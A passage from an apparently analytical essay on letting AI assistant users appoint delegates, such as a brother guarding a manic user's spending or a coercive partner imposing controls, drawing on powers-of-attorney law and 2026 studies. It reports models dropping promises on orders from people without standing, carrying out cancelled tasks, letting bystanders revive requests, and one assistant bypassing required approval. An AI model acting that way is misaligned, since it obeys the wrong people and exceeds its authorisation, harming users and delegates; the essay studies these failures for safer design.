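| The delegate's word | When Tom wakes | He takes a bold plan or a quarrel for illness |
| Two people agreeing | When both are awake | They miss an episode that only one of them has noticed |
| Signs named in advance | At once, if the software can detect them | A busy week sets them off, or a new kind of episode does not |

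A clinician can apply the full test, and has less to gain from the answer than a brother who may inherit. Dutch law relies on this kind of independence by leaving the decision to a judge with a psychiatrist's report. But a stranger who meets Nadia for half an hour may not realise how unlike herself she is. According to Mind's guide to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, friends and family can assess capacity for simple everyday decisions, while harder ones may need a health professional. Similarly, Tom's word might be enough to delay a purchase until morning, while a restriction that lasts weeks might require a clinician's finding.

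Requiring a second person reduces false alarms but misses more episodes. Suppose that Tom and a friend would each recognise 80% of Nadia's episodes and wrongly suspect one on 10% of ordinary nights. If there were 12 ordinary nights for each episode, Tom would be right 40% of the time when he reported one. If the two judged independently, they would be right 84% of the time when they both reported an episode, but they would both recognise only 64% of her episodes. If Tom first rang the friend and told her that Nadia was ill again, the friend's opinion would add little. The assistant should therefore ask each of them separately what they have seen.

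If Nadia names the signs in advance, nobody has to judge her mental state. She could write that her terms take effect if she sends messages between 1 and 5 a.m. on three nights in a row and then asks for help with a purchase over £2,000. The software can check times and sums, and she has decided for herself what they should lead to, as the UN committee recommends for advance directives. But the signs can appear while she still has capacity, and because she knows what they are, she could avoid them by waiting until after 5 a.m. to send her messages.

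A user can name warning signs only if she knows what her illness looks like, and many people who develop delusions while using chatbots do not. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of such cases at one large medical centre involved patients in a first episode of psychosis. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he became convinced that he could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs, and wrote to several politicians about it. He could not have listed those signs beforehand, but he could have named a friend whose worry would be enough to make the assistant slow down.

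## Valid appointment: free consent, coercion and removal

A friend's worry is a good reason for an assistant to slow down only if the user freely appointed that friend as a delegate. An appointment gives a delegate authority if the delegate accepts it and the user has capacity when she makes it, has the information she needs, is free of pressure and knows its scope. English law sets similar conditions for lasting powers of attorney. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Capacity to make a Lasting Power of Attorney* (2022) points out that a document that fails them "confers no authority".

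| Condition | Check on an English lasting power | How it could fail for an AI delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | An independent person certifies that the donor understands the power | The user fills in the settings page during an episode |
| Information | The donor must understand what follows from signing, and that she can revoke | Nobody tells her how to remove the delegate |
| Freedom from pressure | The same independent person certifies that there is no fraud or undue pressure | Her partner is holding the phone |
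| Known scope | The donor can write limits into the form | She agrees to "safety alerts" without knowing what sets them off |
| Acceptance | Every attorney signs | The delegate never opens the invitation |

The law firm Stone King lists what a donor has to understand, including the likely consequences of appointing different people or nobody. She also has to know that she can revoke the power. Many people do not know this, according to Kay Patterson, who wrote about Australian powers of attorney for the elder abuse website Compass. A user who thinks an appointment is permanent has agreed to something more binding than the real arrangement. A user who adds a self-binding clause needs to understand that she cannot remove her delegate for 72 hours, even if she wants to.

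A court can undo an appointment years later if a condition for its validity was missing at the start. Kapoor, in *Court Of Protection Considers Past Capacity*, describes a man with learning disabilities and schizophrenia who signed a power of attorney in 2009 naming his mother and two brothers. In 2022 the Court of Protection, which deals with people who lack capacity, found that he had lacked the capacity to sign it and ordered its registration cancelled. If an AI system had been sending alerts to a delegate for those 13 years, cancelling the appointment would not erase what the delegate had learned from them.

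### When somebody else makes the choice

Claire has no history of mania, but her assistant's settings now look much like Nadia's. One evening her partner, Martin, took her phone, named himself as her delegate in the assistant's settings, then handed the phone back and watched her press "confirm". The assistant will now tell him if she writes late at night or asks about lawyers. It will not help her spend more than £50 without his agreement, and removing him as delegate takes 72 hours.

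The completed form is only evidence that Claire agreed. If Martin made the decision, he has appointed himself, which he has no right to do. Extra forms would not help, because if Martin could make her complete the first, he could make her complete the others too.

Some pressure is compatible with free consent. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Coercion* (1987) that a threat invalidates consent when it is a threat to do something wrong and the other person has no reasonable alternative to giving in. Suppose Tom had told Nadia that he would stop lending her money unless she appointed someone. Tom is entitled to stop lending his own money, so Nadia's consent would be valid. Claire's consent would be invalid if she gave it because Martin threatened to hit her.

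But perhaps Martin made no threat and only said that a woman with nothing to hide wouldn't object, and Claire has deferred to him for years. English law can still treat this as *undue influence*, the unfair use of one's hold over someone to get her agreement. In *Etridge* (2001), the leading case, the House of Lords held that a court can infer undue influence if one person trusted another with her affairs and the transaction calls for an explanation that the other fails to give. A £50 limit on a healthy woman's spending calls for an explanation, whereas Nadia's past episodes would explain the limit on hers.

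A bank, like an assistant's maker, sees a willing customer but not what happened at home. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) concerned a woman whose partner had used undue influence to get her to join a £384,000 remortgage. The bank understood that £39,500 of the loan would pay off his car loan and credit card. Three lower courts held that the bank had no duty to look into her consent because the couple were borrowing jointly. The Supreme Court unanimously held that if more than a trivial part of a joint loan pays one partner's debts, the lender must take set steps to make sure the other partner understands the risk. Otherwise, that partner can have the lender's claim on them set aside.

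The court preferred this fixed rule to assessing each loan as a whole, partly because the risk of undue influence varies endlessly and lenders are in no position to judge it. The maker of an assistant is even less able to judge that risk. It could likewise avoid guessing which couples are unhappy by checking privately with every user who lets someone receive her information, restrict her or delay his own removal as delegate.

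In the *Etridge* procedure, a solicitor explains the transaction to the wife without her husband present. The solicitor's job is to make sure she understands it. Unless he knows of something suspicious, however, he need not satisfy himself that she is free of undue influence, as Estates Gazette explains. Claire may understand her settings perfectly but have agreed to them because she was frightened.

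### Safeguards around a power of attorney

The law requires someone to check directly whether the donor of a lasting power is under pressure. The donor signs first, in front of an independent witness. A *certificate provider* then confirms that she understands the power and that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to make her create it. The attorneys sign next, and someone applies to register the document with the Office of the Public Guardian, the government agency that keeps the register.

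The certificate provider must have known the donor well for at least two years or have relevant professional skills, such as those of a doctor or solicitor. The Law Society's *Can I be my aunt's certificate provider* warns that relatives of the donor or the attorneys do not qualify. The Office of the Public Guardian (2024) advises that the provider should "ideally" speak to the donor separately and in private.

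A careless certificate provider gives the donor little protection. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *LPAs* describes a 2023 case in which the only evidence of a check was that the provider had asked, "are you happy with the LPA?" Mrs Justice Lieven held that a signed certificate was not enough, because the provider must have formed an opinion about whether the donor understood the power and whether anyone was pressuring them. She added that in many cases nobody questions a power of attorney once it exists. A settings page that asked Claire whether she was happy with her delegate would be just as weak a check.

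The official guide, *LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney*, describes two further safeguards. The donor can name up to five people to be notified before the power is registered, and they can object if they suspect fraud or pressure. She can also instruct her attorneys to send annual accounts to her brothers and sisters. Both safeguards are optional, so someone pressuring her as she fills in the form can tell her to leave them out.

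Under *Part 1 Persons who lack capacity* of the Mental Capacity Act, the Court of Protection can remove an attorney if someone obtained the power by fraud or undue pressure, or if the attorney exceeds his authority or acts against the donor's best interests. It can leave any other attorneys in place. However, the court can revoke the power only if the donor lacks the capacity to revoke it herself. If she has capacity, the court can block registration, but once the power is registered, only she can revoke it.

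That rule doesn't protect someone like Claire, who has capacity but is afraid to use it. The High Court can sometimes help, but only if somebody finds out about her and brings a case. In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), which involved an elderly couple whose son was accused of controlling them, the Court of Appeal confirmed that judges can protect adults who have capacity but are under coercion.

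### How often attorneys abuse their powers

The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives the latest figures for England and Wales. The register held 10.6 million powers of attorney at the end of the year. The agency received 13,183 concerns, 17% more than the year before, and accepted 3,645 of them for investigation. It closed 2,982 investigations, of which 13% led to court action and 5% to alternatives such as asking the attorney for revised accounts. The other 82% needed no further action.

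The rate of about one concern for every 800 powers may understate abuse, because it includes only what someone noticed and reported. If attorneys abused 1% of registered powers, there would be about 106,000 cases, and the agency would have heard of only one in eight, even if every concern were justified and about a different attorney. The rate also looks lower because many registered powers are not yet in use, and higher because some of the concerns are about deputies, whom the court appoints.

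The 82% combines cases in which investigators found no evidence with cases that they resolved, so it doesn't show that most complaints were false either. In one resolved case, a care home was about to evict a woman over unpaid fees because her attorneys could not decide whether to sell her house. The investigators found no abuse, but they helped the attorneys arrange payment, and the care home withdrew the eviction notice. The agency has also cut its count of investigations closed in the previous year from 3,465 to 2,959, after finding that it had included older cases.

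A survey can find abuse that nobody reported to an agency. In the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *Elder abuse in Australia*, 13% of people aged 65 and over with an active power of attorney reported some form of elder abuse, compared with 17% of those without one. This difference does not show that powers of attorney protect people, because poorer people were less likely to have made one and may suffer more abuse for other reasons. The survey also counted abuse by anyone, so it does not show how often the attorney was responsible. Its nationally representative sample of 7,000 older people excluded those in residential care, who may depend on their attorneys most.

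Children of the donor made up 70% of the attorneys. The Australian Institute of Family Studies' *Powers of attorney and financial abuse of older people in Australia* lists a relative's sense of entitlement to the person's assets, diminished capacity and dependence on someone for care as risk factors. It adds that some attorneys misuse their powers because they do not understand their duties. Explaining to Tom what he may and may not do would therefore be a simple safeguard, though it would have no effect on Martin.

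### Surveillance by people close to the user

Abuse by a delegate may not involve money. Levy and Schneier (2020), in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, review how partners, relatives and friends invade each other's privacy. In one survey they cite, 31% of participants admitted looking through someone else's phone without permission in the past year. Ordinary security works badly against such people because they know the answers to security questions and are in the room when a verification code arrives. One woman unlocked her husband's phone by placing his hand on the fingerprint reader while he slept.

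The same person can also be motivated by both care and control. In one of their examples, a husband wants to see when his wife is on her way home so that he can start dinner, but also to make sure she isn't going near someone's house. Asking Martin why he wants alerts would therefore reveal little about whether he also wants control, since he might sincerely answer that he worries about her.

Levy and Schneier point out that consent becomes circular when the person watching can also consent on behalf of the person being watched. For example, a relative who wants a camera in a nursing home resident's room may also have the legal authority to agree to it. A delegate who could approve wider access for himself would be in the same position, so only the user should be able to extend the delegate's scope.

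Couples may never have agreed on what each can see on the other's phone. *Talking about privacy always feels like opening a can of worms* (2026), a study of partners' phone use, finds that they often manage privacy by avoiding conversations about boundaries. An assistant's maker therefore can't assume that a woman whose partner knows her passcode has agreed to let him read her chats. Appointing a partner as a delegate would force the couple to have that conversation. That could be useful for Nadia and Tom, but it would give Martin a chance to demand an answer.

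Accountability apps are the existing products most like a delegate who is entitled to be told what the user does. Covenant Eyes, which is popular in American churches, takes screenshots of a user's device and reports to an "ally", usually to help the user give up pornography. For someone who wants this, the app is a mild Ulysses contract, because he expects the thought of his ally to deter him. In 2022 the journalist Dhruv Mehrotra reported in *WIRED* on a man who had told a leader of his church that he was gay. The man said the leader asked him the following week to install Covenant Eyes and within a month was sending him accusing emails about what he had viewed. He could have refused to install it, but the leader would have drawn conclusions from a refusal too.

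A narrower report does less damage if the recipient is the wrong person. Soberlink is a breathalyser with facial recognition. If a parent with a history of alcoholism fails a test before seeing the children, it texts the other parent. Courts sometimes order its use, so the user doesn't always choose the recipient. But the recipient learns only one fact, which they need for one decision, whereas a Covenant Eyes ally may learn about much of the user's private life.

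An alert can also go to the person who is causing the harm. In discussing ChatGPT's trusted contacts, *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) warns that a guardian who monitors a user "could even be the perpetrator of harm". This warning is the researchers' own, not a finding from their interviews with 19 American practitioners who work with young people. Those interviews took place in the summer of 2025, before the feature existed.

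The practitioners did raise the underlying problem when they read chatbots' replies to invented messages from children. One thought that talking to a mother who might be using drugs could put the child in more danger. When a chatbot directed a child to the mother in one scenario, one practitioner thought the advice could be very dangerous and another endorsed it. If experienced professionals disagree about whom it is safe to tell, software that has only the user's messages to go on will sometimes get it wrong. Adults who choose their own contacts are safer in that respect than children, but Claire did not choose hers.

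### Removing the delegate

Letting a user dismiss her delegate immediately would allow Claire to remove Martin, but Nadia would then remove Tom at 3 a.m. and lose the protection she arranged. Both women would send the assistant much the same request, and Levy and Schneier doubt that a website could tell when someone is acting under threat.

Many people could be in Claire's position, because even rare misuse by controlling partners could trap as many users as the lock protects. Suppose that 1% of a million users have bipolar disorder and a tenth of them set up a lock like Nadia's. Suppose also that 5% of the million live with a controlling partner, and that one in fifty of those partners imposes a lock. Each group would then have 1,000 users. These rates are assumptions, but Levy and Schneier cite an estimate that nearly one in three women and one in six men experience abuse at some point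 in their lives.

Removing a delegate is also risky. Cutting off a controlling partner without an innocent explanation shows him that the victim no longer trusts him, and he may become more violent. Victims' advocates therefore sometimes advise leaving his access in place for a while. Levy and Schneier criticise Apple for notifying people when someone stops sharing her location with them. ChatGPT creates the same danger by messaging a contact whom the user has removed.

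Tom can use the three-day delay only if he knows that Nadia has asked to remove him. But if the assistant also tells Martin that Claire has asked to remove him, Claire faces three days with him after he learns of her request. The assistant could instead keep the request from the delegate and tell someone else the user had named, such as Nadia's psychiatric nurse.

The delay could also be limited to the delegate's authority to instruct the assistant. Nadia's spending limit would then last through the night, but Tom would receive no more warnings. Claire could stop the reports to Martin immediately, but the £50 limit might still prevent the assistant from booking her a train to her sister's, so a lock should never cover small sums or requests for help.

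If a friend could act as a second delegate and approve Tom's removal, Nadia would not have to wait three days when she was well and had a good reason, but she would need to plan for the friend becoming unavailable. Under English law, if attorneys have to decide jointly and one stops acting, the others also lose their power over joint decisions, unless the donor has provided for this. Under a similar rule, Nadia could lose her lock if her friend resigned.

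Claire would benefit only if the second person were on her side, and Martin would probably choose his mother. The company could instead ask Claire privately to name someone to notify. That person would learn of Martin's appointment and could object to it, but would receive no other information about Claire.

**Private confirmation.** Asking Nadia in private at 3 a.m. would not help, because nobody is pressuring her and she would sincerely ask for Tom's removal. She should be asked in the spring, before the lock takes effect. Claire would have to be asked when Martin was not there, perhaps through her doctor or in a call to her workplace, since he can read her phone.

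If Claire refuses, the company has to stop Martin from finding out. It could blame a technical fault and reject 5% of genuine appointments at random to make the excuse believable. But if Martin already thought there was an even chance that Claire would refuse, a rejection would make him 95% sure that she had. Even if the company rejected half of all genuine appointments, he would still be 67% sure.

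The company could hide her refusal better by letting the appointment appear to succeed and then sending no alerts. Martin would expect silence most of the time, though he could test the system by typing a late-night message himself. He could test a spending limit even more easily. The company would also be deliberately deceiving some delegates, and Tom could not take silence as a sign that Nadia was well.

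If every appointment lapsed after a year unless the user renewed it in private, Claire would have a more ordinary excuse, because she could tell Martin that she had forgotten. Levy and Schneier recommend periodic prompts because people's preferences change as their relationships do. Nadia's appointment would need an extension if an episode were under way on the expiry date.

Claire needs a way to report Martin that leaves no trace on her phone, so the company can't send a confirmation email or store the report in her chat history. It could offer a button that instantly switches to a harmless page, as some websites for victims of domestic abuse do. It could also accept reports by telephone or from a friend's device.

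The Office of the Public Guardian opened an online service for reporting concerns in October 2025 and received more than 1,200 reports through it by the end of the reporting year. The Office's procedure would not suit Claire, because it investigates attorneys when the donor lacks capacity and explains to the attorney any concern that could lead to an application for his removal. That is fair to an attorney who may be innocent, but it would alert Martin.

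Tom deserves fairness too, because Nadia might use the channel during an episode, believing that he is stealing from her. The agency's investigations take 198 working days on average, against a target of 70, so no company is likely to establish the truth quickly. A report would have to take effect without proof, which is a reason to limit what it does. It could stop the delegate's alerts and new instructions immediately but keep the existing spending limit for three days. If Nadia's accusation is false, she loses her brother's help for a while, but the assistant still won't help her spend her savings. If Claire's is true, Martin receives no more alerts, and someone trained in domestic abuse can help her plan what to do before he notices.

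## How language models treat a named delegate

A freely made appointment protects the user only if the assistant acts on the right person's word. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated company chat where a team shares one assistant. The assistant has promised Alice to book the Maple meeting room for Friday once the agenda is final. Before the agenda is final, someone writes that the room is no longer needed. Whether the assistant should still book the room depends on who wrote the message.

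### Standing as a set of people

Wei and colleagues call Alice the *creditor*, the person to whom the assistant owes the promise. A commitment *c* consists of an agent, a creditor, an action and the condition under which the action falls due. The people with standing over it form a set:

St(*c*) = {the creditor} ∪ {anyone the creditor named to decide on *c*} ∪ {anyone the operator's policy allows to release *c*}

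Only a member of this set can cancel the promise. Alice's manager isn't a member unless Alice or the policy includes her, but a junior colleague is if Alice named him. Each promise has its own set, so the same colleague may be able to cancel the promise about the room but not the promise to give Alice a report.

Other messages count as evidence. If a colleague reports that Alice no longer wants the room, the assistant should ask Alice. If he says Maple is closed on Friday, the assistant should check whether it is. If Alice has cancelled and he writes "go ahead after all", he needs authority to revive the request, just as he would have needed authority to cancel it.

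The researchers wrote fifteen situations, which they call cells. In one, nobody cancels the request. In eight, the creditor, her named delegate, another colleague or her manager cancels it, outright or by hinting. In the other six, a bot posts a cancellation, a colleague or the manager reports that the creditor has cancelled, a colleague makes a true or a false claim that the task is impossible, or a colleague revives a request that the creditor cancelled. They combined each cell with two policies (a stated rule or none), two waiting times, eight tasks and three wordings, for a total of 1,440 scripted episodes. They tuned their prompts on two of the tasks and reported results for six models on the remaining 1,080 episodes.

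A model can make two errors. It can drop a promise on the word of someone without standing, which the researchers call *unauthorized release*, or carry out a promise that someone with standing has cancelled, which they call *override*. A test has to measure both, because a model could avoid the first error by never dropping a promise and the second by dropping every promise.

### Whom the models obeyed

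When the researchers stated no rule, two of the larger models obeyed almost anyone who gave a plain order. After a colleague without standing told them to drop the task, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%, mostly without asking anyone. The models would have dropped some of those tasks anyway, since they also dropped 31% and 17% of promises that nobody had cancelled. Those failures were partly the researchers' fault, because one task was to post an announcement whose text they had left out. But the failures are far too few to explain the 89% and 83%. Oddly, when a colleague only suggested that the task was unnecessary, gpt-6.1-sol checked with the creditor in 92% of runs.

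Smaller models tended to make the opposite error. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the task in 69% of runs after the creditor herself had cancelled it outright. In one transcript it agreed not to book the room, then lost track of the cancellation and booked the room a few turns later, when the agenda became final. When the researchers let the model reason before answering, it carried out the task after 33% of all valid cancellations, down from 67%, but it also dropped promises more often at the request of people without standing to cancel them.

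Both errors could hurt Nadia. With the first, the assistant could obey a friend in a shared chat who tells it to ignore Tom's spending limit. With the second, it could politely acknowledge Tom's cancellation of an order but place the order anyway, and Tom would find out the next day.

The models obeyed a named delegate at least as often as they obeyed the creditor, which is encouraging, but they were much worse at telling her what the delegate had done. Without a stated rule, each model told the creditor about her delegate's cancellation in at most 19% of runs, and the two OpenAI models never did. The true rates may be lower, because the model that classified these messages counted them as telling her more readily than the human who checked a sample. If Tom cancelled something while Nadia was well, she might learn of it only when it didn't arrive.

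Second-hand reports matter just as much for a delegate, because the easiest way to bypass Tom is to write "Tom says it's fine". When a colleague or the manager reported that the creditor had cancelled, four of the six models checked with her in at most 10% of runs. Qwen3.8-27B checked in 32% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 44%.

Five of the models also let a bystander revive a cancelled request in 67% to 100% of runs, often without waiting for the condition that the creditor had set. Only gpt-6.1-sol usually refused, reviving the request in 8% of runs. A controlling partner could exploit this after losing his position. If Claire stopped the reports to Martin, he could type that she had changed her mind.

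### What a rule repaired and what a ledger repaired

The researchers then added a one-paragraph policy to the assistant's standing instructions. The policy allows only the requester or someone she has named to cancel a request, and being her manager is not enough. The assistant must check with her if anyone else tries to cancel, and tell her if her delegate does.

With the policy, the larger models mostly stopped obeying the wrong people. gpt-6.1-sol dropped promises without checking in 1% of the relevant runs, down from 28%. It also handled every outright cancellation by a delegate correctly, including telling the creditor. But the policy did little to help models that forgot cancellations, and gpt-6-luna's override rate more than doubled.

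To find out why, Wei and colleagues gave the models correct information about each promise after every message. A note identifying the creditor and her named delegate reduced unauthorized release, but it made three models more likely to carry out cancelled promises, apparently because it still listed the commitment as open. When the note also included whether anyone had validly released the promise, Gemma's override rate fell from 74% to 32% and gpt-6-luna's from 37% to 3%.

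No real assistant has a perfectly reliable source for such notes, so the researchers let the models keep their own. Each model could record a promise in a ledger, mark it as open, released, done or on hold, and name who caused the change. Each model received the ledger again after every message.

| Model | Cancelled promises carried out: no help | With policy | With ledger | Episodes handled correctly: no help | With policy | With both |
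|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 62% | 6% | 32% | 44% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 8% | 0% | 35% | 63% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 43% | 4% | 36% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 25% | 24% | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 49% | 0% | 29% | 49% | 83% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% | 0% | Not tested | 50% | 81% | Not tested |

The ledger nearly eliminated override in every model that had the problem except Llama. Without the policy, however, it made the other error worse. The models recorded a cancellation by someone without standing as valid in 42% to 85% of runs, then acted on that record. Adding the ledger to the policy improved all five models' scores, but only gpt-6-luna's improvement was clearly larger than chance could explain.

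The best score in the table is 83%. Excluding the faulty announcement task, gpt-6.1-sol reached 90% with the policy alone. That would be good enough for meeting rooms but is hard to accept for a brother's limit on £40,000. The episodes were also short. The longer wait was twenty steps of office chat, whereas Nadia's terms have to remain in force from spring to autumn.

### When the delegate and the user disagree

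None of the 1,440 episodes includes a conflict between a delegate and the person who appointed him. When the assistant asked the creditor about her delegate's cancellation, she was scripted to tell it to leave the matter to him. The study therefore shows whether models recognise a delegate whom the user still supports, but not how they respond after the user withdraws that support, which is when Nadia's difficulty with Tom starts.

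The definition of standing does not settle Nadia's case either, because the creditor, the person to whom the promise was made, always has standing. No policy can remove it, though a policy can extend standing to other people. If the assistant promised Nadia in the spring that it would wait 72 hours, she can release it from that promise at 3 a.m.

Following Schelling's point about promises, Nadia could have the assistant make its promise to Tom instead. Tom would then be the creditor, and Nadia's message would count as someone else's attempt to cancel it. But two of the larger models obeyed that kind of order in 83% and 89% of runs, and they might obey Nadia even more readily because she is the assistant's own user, not just another participant in the channel. With the policy in place, both models usually consulted the creditor instead, which here would mean waiting for Tom to wake up.

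There is better evidence on how models react when a user rejects their advice. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user mentioned thoughts of suicide. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line or a trusted person, the user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

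Every chatbot recommended help, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how many refusals they continued through. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at the first refusal, continuing through an average of 0.01 out of ten, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations.

Chatbots that stopped recommending help did not always stop asking about the user's safety. The four Claude models asked about it in nearly every reply after a refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked once the subject had changed. But the chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support in place of a brother, which is worrying.

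When the user expressed an intention to act, the chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals than when she expressed a passive wish to be dead, but their odds of returning to the recommendation after the change of subject were about ten times as high.

These users had appointed nobody and left no advance instructions, and the researchers gave the chatbots no standing instructions. A model might persist longer if Nadia had asked it to. Still, the results suggest that how the assistant behaves after she says "don't bring Tom into this" would depend heavily on which model she used. It could also change with an update, since the newer version gave up sooner in all five pairs of versions tested. She would do better to write down how often the assistant should suggest ringing Tom than to rely on its default behaviour.

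Nadia could also ask the model to find out why she objects to involving Tom. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping them. Nadia may not want Tom involved because she is manic, or because he told their parents last time. Suggesting him a third time would not reveal which.

### Why a rank cannot express a scope

Other designers have tried ranking users to settle disputes between them. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user an authority level from 1 to 10, and when instructions conflict, the assistant should follow the user with the higher level. For example, a chief executive tells the assistant to halt work on a new model, while an engineer asks it to continue and to post updates on his blog. The assistant has to follow the chief executive's instruction and refuse the engineer's.

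The best of the 26 models tested were good at choosing the right instructions. Gemini-3-Pro scored 97.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both accepting a bad instruction and refusing a good one. Carrying them out was harder when users disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly followed 94.2% of compatible instructions but 86.8% of conflicting ones, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 fell from 86% to 62%.

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) moves the ranking of users out of the model and into the surrounding software. Before the model answers, one module looks up each user's authority level and what that user may see. Another plans whom to satisfy and must always put the highest-ranking user first. A separate copy of the model then answers each user without seeing other users' conversations, and a final check blocks any reply containing protected text. When instructions conflicted, this raised the accuracy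 of the weakest of four models from 31% to 78%, and the other three improved too.

A single rank cannot describe Tom's position, because he must outrank Nadia for his spending limit to hold against her, but she must outrank him to decide whether the assistant helps with a song at 4 a.m. If they have equal ranks, the result depends on the rule for breaking ties. If the latest message wins, as it does within one level of OpenAI's chain of command, a later message from Nadia cancels the limit.

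It would not be enough for the designer to give Tom one rank for purchases and another for songs, because his authority also depends on the date, whether a trigger has occurred and whether Nadia has asked to remove him. He would need a separate rank for each combination, which would be a clumsy way of writing down his scope.

A person's rank is also a poor guide to what they should be told. A sister who is entitled to warnings but cannot give instructions should rank below Nadia in every conflict, but that doesn't determine which warnings she should receive. Both groups of researchers used lists of who may see what for this part of their tests, and a list works quite well for this kind of entitlement.

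Yang and colleagues use a fixed hierarchy as a setting in their test but do not recommend one for real products, where they think authority should come from explicit policies on ownership, delegation and consent. A hierarchy may be reasonable in a company, where a chief executive outranks an engineer on most matters. Neither Nadia nor Tom outranks the other in general, and she gave him authority over only one part of her life.

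The confidentiality tests are also relevant to delegates, because Tom may ask for more than Nadia agreed to share. Claude-Sonnet-5 protected restricted information 99.7% of the time in the first round of questions but 91.1% by the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol rarely leaked restricted information, but scored only 60.4 out of 100 for helping people who were entitled to an answer. A model like that might not give Tom the warning he was appointed to receive.

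Fan and colleagues report a perfect score for privacy with all four models. The score is weak evidence of privacy because they count a leak only when a reply contains a listed piece of text, and their final check blocks every such reply. A paraphrase would pass the check and not be counted as a leak. If the protected text were "Nadia is manic", the assistant could still tell Tom that his sister had not slept since Tuesday and was talking very fast.

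### What researchers have not yet tested

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but came to involve other people, and identifies 118 cases of risk. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of these, only proposed one for 70, and offered none for the other 16. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, not how often things go wrong. Workplaces and other organisations account for 31 cases. Health and care account for seven and households for six, though people would be more likely to appoint a delegate in those settings.

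In several of the cases, assistants accepted superficial signs that someone was the owner, gave in to pressure from outsiders, or took on obligations to people they did not work for. Researchers have had some success training or instructing a model to stay loyal to the person it represents, but such a model may also refuse reasonable requests from others. An assistant too loyal to Nadia might treat every instruction from Tom as an attack on her.

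The most important problem for a delegate is that an assistant may act without valid permission. Chen and colleagues found no tested method that reliably prevents an invalid approval from leading to a real transaction. In one study they reviewed, an assistant bypassed the required approval and the booking went through. The software therefore has to check Tom's authority when his message arrives and again just before payment, because Nadia may have removed him or his appointment may have expired in between.

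### A record for Tom

Engineers have already worked out much of what such a check needs. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, distinguish three tasks. *Authentication* confirms who someone is, *authorization* determines what that person may do, and *auditability* lets others verify afterwards that nobody has altered the record. They propose a *delegation token*, a digital document that a user signs to let an AI agent act for her. It names the user and the agent, sets the limits of the permission, and states when it expires and how to check whether she has revoked it. It can also specify where to log the agent's actions.

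Their design is for a person who delegates to software, whereas Nadia delegates to her brother and wants the software to recognise him. The same contents work for both. Tom's record might look like this, with the 72-hour delay now protecting only the spending limit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Appointed by | Nadia, from her own account, 14 April 2026 |
| Delegate | Tom, her brother; accepted 16 April 2026 |
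| Proof of identity | A login key stored on Tom's phone; emails and pasted messages do not count |
| May be told | That the warning sign below has appeared, without quotations |
| May instruct | Raise or lower the limit on purchases the assistant helps with |
| Limit until he changes it | £2,000 in total over any seven days |
| May not | Read conversations, extend his own powers or name a substitute |
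| Trigger | Limit: none, in force from acceptance. Warnings: messages between 1 and 5 a.m. on three nights in a row |
| Expiry | 14 April 2027, or 30 days later if the warning sign appeared in the previous fortnight |
| Revocation | Warnings stop at once; the limit ends 72 hours after Nadia asks, if she then confirms |
| Status | In force; no changes since acceptance |
| Log | Every instruction, warning and blocked purchase, open to Nadia |
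| Signature | Nadia's digital signature over all the terms above except the status and log |

Nadia doesn't have to write it in this form. South and colleagues suggest that the user describe her wishes in ordinary language, that a model turn them into precise rules, and that the user then check those rules. The check matters because small choices of wording can defeat a rule's purpose. If the model had translated "large purchases" as any single payment over £2,000, Nadia could have sent the £40,000 in 21 instalments. The limit in the record therefore applies to total payments over seven days.

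When an instruction arrives in Tom's name, the software would make these checks in order:

1. Is the appointment in force today, or has it expired or ended?
2. Did the sender prove that he is Tom?
3. Does the instruction fall within what he may do?
4. If that power has a trigger, has it occurred?
5. Has Nadia started to revoke the power, and if so, has the delay run out?

Suppose Nadia sends her message at 3.04 a.m. on 9 October. The £40,000 payment exceeds the limit, so the payment software blocks it, whatever she says to the model. Her request to remove Tom is valid, so the status changes to "removal requested, due 3.04 a.m. on 12 October" and Tom stops receiving warnings. If she adds that he has agreed to the purchase, the software asks him to confirm with his own key and changes nothing until he does. On 12 October, the software asks Nadia whether she still wants him removed.

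The model should see the current status after every message, since the experiments with ledgers suggest that a list of names without a status could lead it to keep obeying Tom after his removal. But it should not be able to edit the record, because models that kept their own ledgers often wrote down the wrong person's cancellation. Wei and colleagues also cite other work in which an agent's memory lost a revocation and so kept the old permission. The software should change the status only when Nadia or Tom does something it can verify.

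A login key proves that someone is using Tom's phone, but not that the person is Tom. It would stop a stranger who emails in his name, but not a sister who is staying at his flat and knows his passcode. A second check for large increases, such as a call to Tom, would help. Automatic voice recognition may not, because relatives often sound alike, and Chen and colleagues list protection against people with similar voices as untested.

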